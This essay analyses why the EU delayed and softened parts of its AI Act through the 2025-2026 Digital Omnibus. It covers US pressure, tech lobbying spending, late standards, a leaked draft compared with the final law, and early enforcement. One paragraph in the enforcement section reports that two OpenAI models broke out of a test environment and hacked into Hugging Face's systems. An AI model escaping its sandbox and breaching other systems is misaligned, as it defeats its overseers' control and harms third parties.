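The signatories of the March letter suspected that American pressure lay behind the third draft. Benifei told Meyer it would be "very naive" to think Europe could satisfy the Trump administration with such concessions, "because it would never be enough". Teresa Ribera, the Spanish socialist who runs EU competition policy, took a similar view of a larger dispute that summer.

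In late July 2025, the EU and the United States agreed on a trade deal. A month later, days after the two sides published the details, President Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose tech rules or taxes "discriminate" against American companies. Ribera then told Moens and Foy in an interview that the EU must be ready to walk away from the deal if Trump carried out the threat. The Irish Times reprinted their article as *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025).

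Ribera was defending the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and did not mention the AI Act. She argued that the EU had been "nice" in the trade talks to rebuild trust, but could not be "subject to the will of a third country". She said American companies made large profits in Europe and had to follow the same laws as everyone else. She also asked whether there was still a trade agreement if Washington wanted to reopen those laws.

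Her concern had a basis, because people involved in the talks told the FT that the United States had pressed for changes to the digital rules. If the EU gave way once, it would have little reason to expect the demands to stop. But much of the harm from walking away from the deal would have fallen on exporters such as carmakers, who have nothing to do with platform regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president and Ribera's boss, had praised the deal for bringing "stability and predictability". Ribera could not end the deal on her own, and the Commission had begun carrying out its side that same week by moving to lower tariffs on American goods.

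On a trip to Washington in March 2026, she told the chief executives of Google, Amazon and Meta that the EU's rules for the largest platforms were not up for negotiation, MLex reported.

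## What moved Brussels, and how far the reports held up

Moens's FT report of 7 November 2025 on a planned pause to parts of the AI Act drew on a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus and an unnamed senior official. The official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act and other digital laws. The Irish Times reprint attributed the plan to pressure from big tech companies and the US government, but also mentioned complaints from European groups and the EU's wish to compete with the United States and China.

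### American pressure

The official's remark is the most direct evidence of American influence on the AI Act itself, since Puzder and Ribera were arguing about the laws on platforms. But "engaging" could mean anything from listening politely to agreeing on wording, and governments often talk to the Commission about laws that affect their companies. The remark shows that Brussels and Washington discussed the Act, but not whether the talks changed the draft.

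The FT did give a reason Brussels might have listened. It reported that EU officials feared Trump would cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine or start a trade war, and that those fears had already led the EU to accept the trade deal that summer.

Moens and Foy had found a clearer case in July 2025, when they reported that the Commission had stalled its investigation of X under the Digital Services Act during the trade talks. Late technical standards and weak growth cannot explain that delay, because neither affects whether X broke the law. The legal complexity of the case could also have caused a delay, but the trade talks are the more likely explanation. The Commission fined X €120 million in December, so if American pressure protected the company, it did so for only a few months.

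### What lobbyists spent

Corporate pressure is easier to measure. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives their earlier totals as €113 million for 2023 and €97 million for 2021. The totals come from what the industry's companies and trade bodies declared in the EU's transparency register. TechCentral.ie (2025) counted 733 of these companies and trade bodies. Meta declared the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

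The groups also estimated that the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023 and more than Parliament's 720 members. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, and that AI regulation and the Code of Practice were frequent subjects. The meetings are better evidence than the spending total, which covers every digital law and includes European companies.

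Both groups campaign against corporate influence, but the companies declared the sums themselves. The register's weak rules are a larger problem. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of Parliament, points out that no law requires companies to register and that there are no effective sanctions. The real total may therefore be higher. A newer study by the same groups, LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026), gives only €73 million for tech lobbying, but it leaves out everyone who declared less than €1 million, so the lower figure does not mean that spending halved.

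Spending on this scale does not prove that the lobbying worked. The industry's budget also grew between 2021 and 2023, when the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act and agreed on the AI Act. Companies spend more when new laws threaten them, so the laws may have prompted the lobbying as well as been shaped by it. The companies say that lobbying helps lawmakers understand complex markets.

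*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, makes the subtler argument that big tech companies have influenced how Europeans see the choice they face. If so, Europe's worry about growth is partly a result of lobbying and cannot count as a separate cause. This is hard to test. Draghi and the European manufacturers who wanted a pause had reasons to worry about growth that did not depend on Meta.

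### Late standards and slow growth

The Commission gave a more ordinary explanation in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 19 November 2025. It said that technical standards were missing and that governments had not yet appointed the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires.

These problems were real. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervising AI. The deadline was August 2025. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) cites a survey by The App Association, a trade group, in which nearly 60% of small European tech businesses said regulation had caused them delays. The group has an interest in that result, but small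 firms had made a similar complaint in their open letter about late standards.

Late standards are a good explanation for the delay to the high-risk duties, but not for why the Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and to stop requiring some companies to register their systems. Those changes were meant to cut costs, and the Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

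The Commission published no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, because one obvious option, which governments and Parliament later chose, was to set a fixed new date for the high-risk duties instead of tying them to the arrival of standards.

The order of events also does not show why Brussels changed course, because it fits several explanations. In July 2025 the Commission had ruled out any pause. Between then and November, the EU reached its trade deal, Trump threatened countries over their tech rules, Draghi asked for a delay to the high-risk stage, and 513 companies and other groups answered a Commission call for evidence on simplification. Standards were late throughout.

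Some of Moens's other reporting suggests that Brussels was not simply giving in to Washington. In September 2025 she reported that the EU planned to shut Big Tech companies out of a new system for sharing customers' financial data. She also reported that the Commission was questioning Apple, Google and Microsoft about online scams. A government desperate to please Washington would probably have done neither. But this evidence is limited, because asking questions carried little risk for the Commission, and European banks stood to gain from keeping Big Tech away from their customers.

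The pattern continued in 2026. *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) describes a speech in which von der Leyen boasted about cutting red tape and, minutes later, announced a new law to protect children online. "It is we who decide our rules, not Big Tech," she said.

### From the leaked draft to the law

The Omnibus changed considerably on its way through the institutions. The table follows its main provisions.

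| Provision | Draft, as the FT reported it | Commission's proposal, 19 November 2025 | Law in force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 | One-year grace period | Start depends on standards or other support; December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 | Not mentioned | Same condition; August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
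| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative AI already on the market | One-year grace period; no fines for transparency breaches until August 2027 | Grace period until 2 February 2027 | Grace period until 2 December 2026 |
| Companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | Not mentioned | Replaced by a duty on the Commission and governments to promote such knowledge | Companies must support staff learning but need not guarantee any level |
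| Registration of systems in high-risk areas that their makers consider harmless | Not mentioned | Abolished | Kept, with a shorter form |
| Supervision | More central, through the AI Office | AI Office supervises many systems built on general-purpose models or part of very large platforms | Broadly the same, with exceptions |

Under the Commission's plan, companies would have had six months to comply once it decided that enough support was available, or twelve for AI in products. Governments disliked the plan. *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that even supporters of a pause were worried, and that some governments asked what would happen if the amendments did not pass before August 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, and *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*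 (Reuters, 2026) reported that critics called it a surrender to Big Tech. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect only six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

Moens's report was right that the EU would postpone high-risk duties and give the AI Office a larger role. The delay was sixteen months for uses such as hiring. The report was less reliable on labelling, where the grace period shrank from a year in the draft to about six months in the proposal and four in the law. Companies have faced fines for breaking the transparency rules since August 2026.

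The FT appears to have been wrong from the start about who the one-year grace period was for. It said the period was for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses, but *LEAKED* (2025), a summary of the leaked text by the law firm CMS, describes it as time for providers of generative AI to add machine-readable watermarks. The FT quoted the draft as letting providers adapt "within a reasonable time without disrupting the market", and the final law uses the same words in a passage about marking AI-generated content. Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, repeated the FT's version for Fortune. Unless the FT had a different draft, the grace period in the leaked text was not the high-risk delay that became law.

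### How much weaker is the Act?

Most of the high-risk duties survive, but the delay will still affect some systems after the new start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts any high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, until its maker significantly changes the design. Under the old timetable, a company that started selling a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same program without complying. Software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but a machine with AI inside could keep its exemption for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

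The law also removes most industrial machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add similar AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028, and it can reduce the Act's duties for other products where existing safety law already gives equal protection. This partly addresses the complaint about overlapping laws. How much it weakens protection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

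Governments and Parliament tightened parts of the package. They restored the registration duty and added the ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed.

These changes count against the theory that Washington was the main cause. The rules that most affect American AI developers are those for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left the main duties in those rules unchanged. The grace period for watermarks, which would have helped the same companies, got shorter at each stage. The biggest concessions went to makers and users of high-risk systems, including many European manufacturers, banks and employers. American companies sell hiring software too, and Washington may have pressed for things it did not get. Still, the result looks more like what European industry had asked for.

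### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, test models and fine companies. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The August 2027 deadline for older models did not change (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

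Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. The Commission had estimated that the Omnibus alone would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The final law calls for "adequate" resources but leaves the money to the EU's normal budget process. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), by an adviser to Axel Voss and a tech analyst, describes a Commission torn between policing companies and courting their governments. If American pressure still matters, it could keep the Commission from opening cases without any change to the law.

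An early test came in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gao reports that Benifei complained the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since.

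The incidents also came up in a November 2026 report by Moens and Foy, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They wrote that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that Trump's midterm losses would make agreement easier. Virkkunen told them that such incidents often cross borders and would probably happen again. The report is good evidence that Brussels adjusts its diplomacy to American politics. It does not show that the EU wrote the Omnibus in the same way, because an EU law, unlike a global pact, does not need Washington's consent.

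### What a leak can tell readers

A leaked draft is good evidence of what some officials had written by a certain day, but weaker evidence of what the Commission will propose, because other departments and the commissioners can change the text before they adopt it. The FT warned that the draft was still under informal discussion and could change before 19 November. Several outlets then repeated the story. Fortune and Semafor relied on the FT, so their reports are not separate confirmation, but the CMS summary sets out the draft's provisions in enough detail to expose a probable mistake.

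Official statements were no better a guide. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out a grace period in July, then told Fortune in November that "no formal decision" had been taken, which was true but gave readers very little information.

The FT did not say who supplied the draft. An official who opposed the changes might have leaked it to rouse critics while the changes could still be stopped. A supporter might have wanted to test the reaction, or to make a delay seem inevitable. The Commission was discussing the draft with national governments, so the leaker may not have worked for the Commission. A leaker's motives affect when a document comes out and which parts get attention, but they matter less once other people can read the text and compare it with the final law.

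The unnamed official's quotation is harder to check. The official may have said that Brussels was "engaging" with Washington to reassure the Americans, to blame them for an unpopular change or to alarm Europeans into resisting it. Minutes of the meetings would help, and earlier drafts might show whether any passage changed after the Americans asked.
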